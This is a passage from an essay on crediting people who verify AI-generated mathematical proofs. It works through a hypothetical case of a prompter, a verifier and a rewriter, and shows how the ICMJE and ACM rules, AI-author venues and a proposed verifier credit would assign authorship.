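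Paying verifiers doesn't replace crediting them publicly, though. A graduate student can use the fee right away, but she will also want the work on her CV when she looks for a job. Payment also gives readers another reason to know the verifier's name, since they will want to find out who paid her.

### Ana, Ben and Chen

Suppose Ana, who isn't an expert in group theory, takes a well-known open question from a published list and gives it to a commercial AI model. She prompts it over a weekend, tells it to try again when it stalls, and ends up with a fifty-page proof that she can't fully follow.

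She sends it to Ben, who works in the area. He spends five days on it, reads every step, and finds that Lemma 7 fails for one family of groups. Changing a word or two won't fix the model's argument, so he devises another one for that family.

Chen then rewrites the proof in twelve pages. She removes a long detour, explains why the main step works, and finds an earlier paper that introduced the method. Nobody at the company that sells the model knows about these contributions.

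Under the ICMJE criteria, Ben has the best claim to authorship. His new argument is part of the proof, so he can point to a substantial contribution, and he becomes an author once he reviews and approves Chen's text and agrees to answer for the paper. Chen wrote the draft, but ICMJE doesn't count drafting as a contribution to the research, so her claim depends on whether an editor treats her simplification as analysis. Ana chose a question that everyone in the field already knew. An editor might call that conception, but would more likely thank her in the acknowledgements. The model can't be an author, and the company did nothing on this paper that would make it one. The authors would disclose their use of the model.

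Under ACM's rule, Ben can show his new argument and Chen her drafts as evidence of what they contributed. Both would have to certify that they are among the creators of the work, which is true of Ben because of his lemma and arguably true of Chen because of her simplified proof. Ana has a record of her prompts, but telling a model to try again is a weak intellectual contribution. Even with Ben and Chen on the byline, an editor could refuse the paper because its main ideas came from the tool.

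A conference that allows AI authors, such as Agents4Science, would list the model first and the humans after it. Agents4Science set no minimum contribution for human co-authors, so Ana could be listed with Ben and Chen. The order would correctly suggest that the model had the main idea, but readers couldn't tell which of the three people had checked the proof. If the model also had an identifier of the kind *AICID* proposes, the identifier would lead readers to the model's operator, Ana, who is the least able of the three to answer questions about the proof.

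With a verifier credit, the paper could state that the model generated the proof at Ana's prompting, that Ben verified it and wrote the new case of Lemma 7, and that Chen rewrote it and searched the literature. Ben can't independently check the case he wrote, so Chen should read it and sign for it. Ben should also read Chen's twelve pages, since those are what other people will use.

| | ICMJE | ACM | AI may be an author | Verifier credit |
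|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Probably acknowledged | Acknowledged | Co-author | Prompter |
| Ben | Author | Author, if ACM accepts the paper | Co-author | Verifier, and author of the new argument in Lemma 7 |
| Chen | Author only if simplifying the proof counts as analysis | Probably an author, if ACM accepts the paper | Co-author | Author of the written account, and verifier of Ben's argument |
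| The model | Disclosed | Disclosed | First author | Named as the source of the proof |
| The company | Named as the tool's maker | Named as the tool's maker | Not an author | Named as the model's maker |

A journal that required authors could list Ben and Chen and print the longer statement directly under their names. The theorem's main idea would still have no human author, and anyone who opened the paper could see that from the statement.

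Suppose Lemma 7 had been right. Ben still spends five days reading every step with the same skill, but finds nothing to repair. Under ICMJE's criteria he probably moves to the acknowledgements, and ACM's rule leaves him there too. Chen might be the only author. The verifier's line changes only in that it no longer mentions Ben's new argument. Readers can still see that he checked the other lemmas, and they know to write to him if one of them is false.
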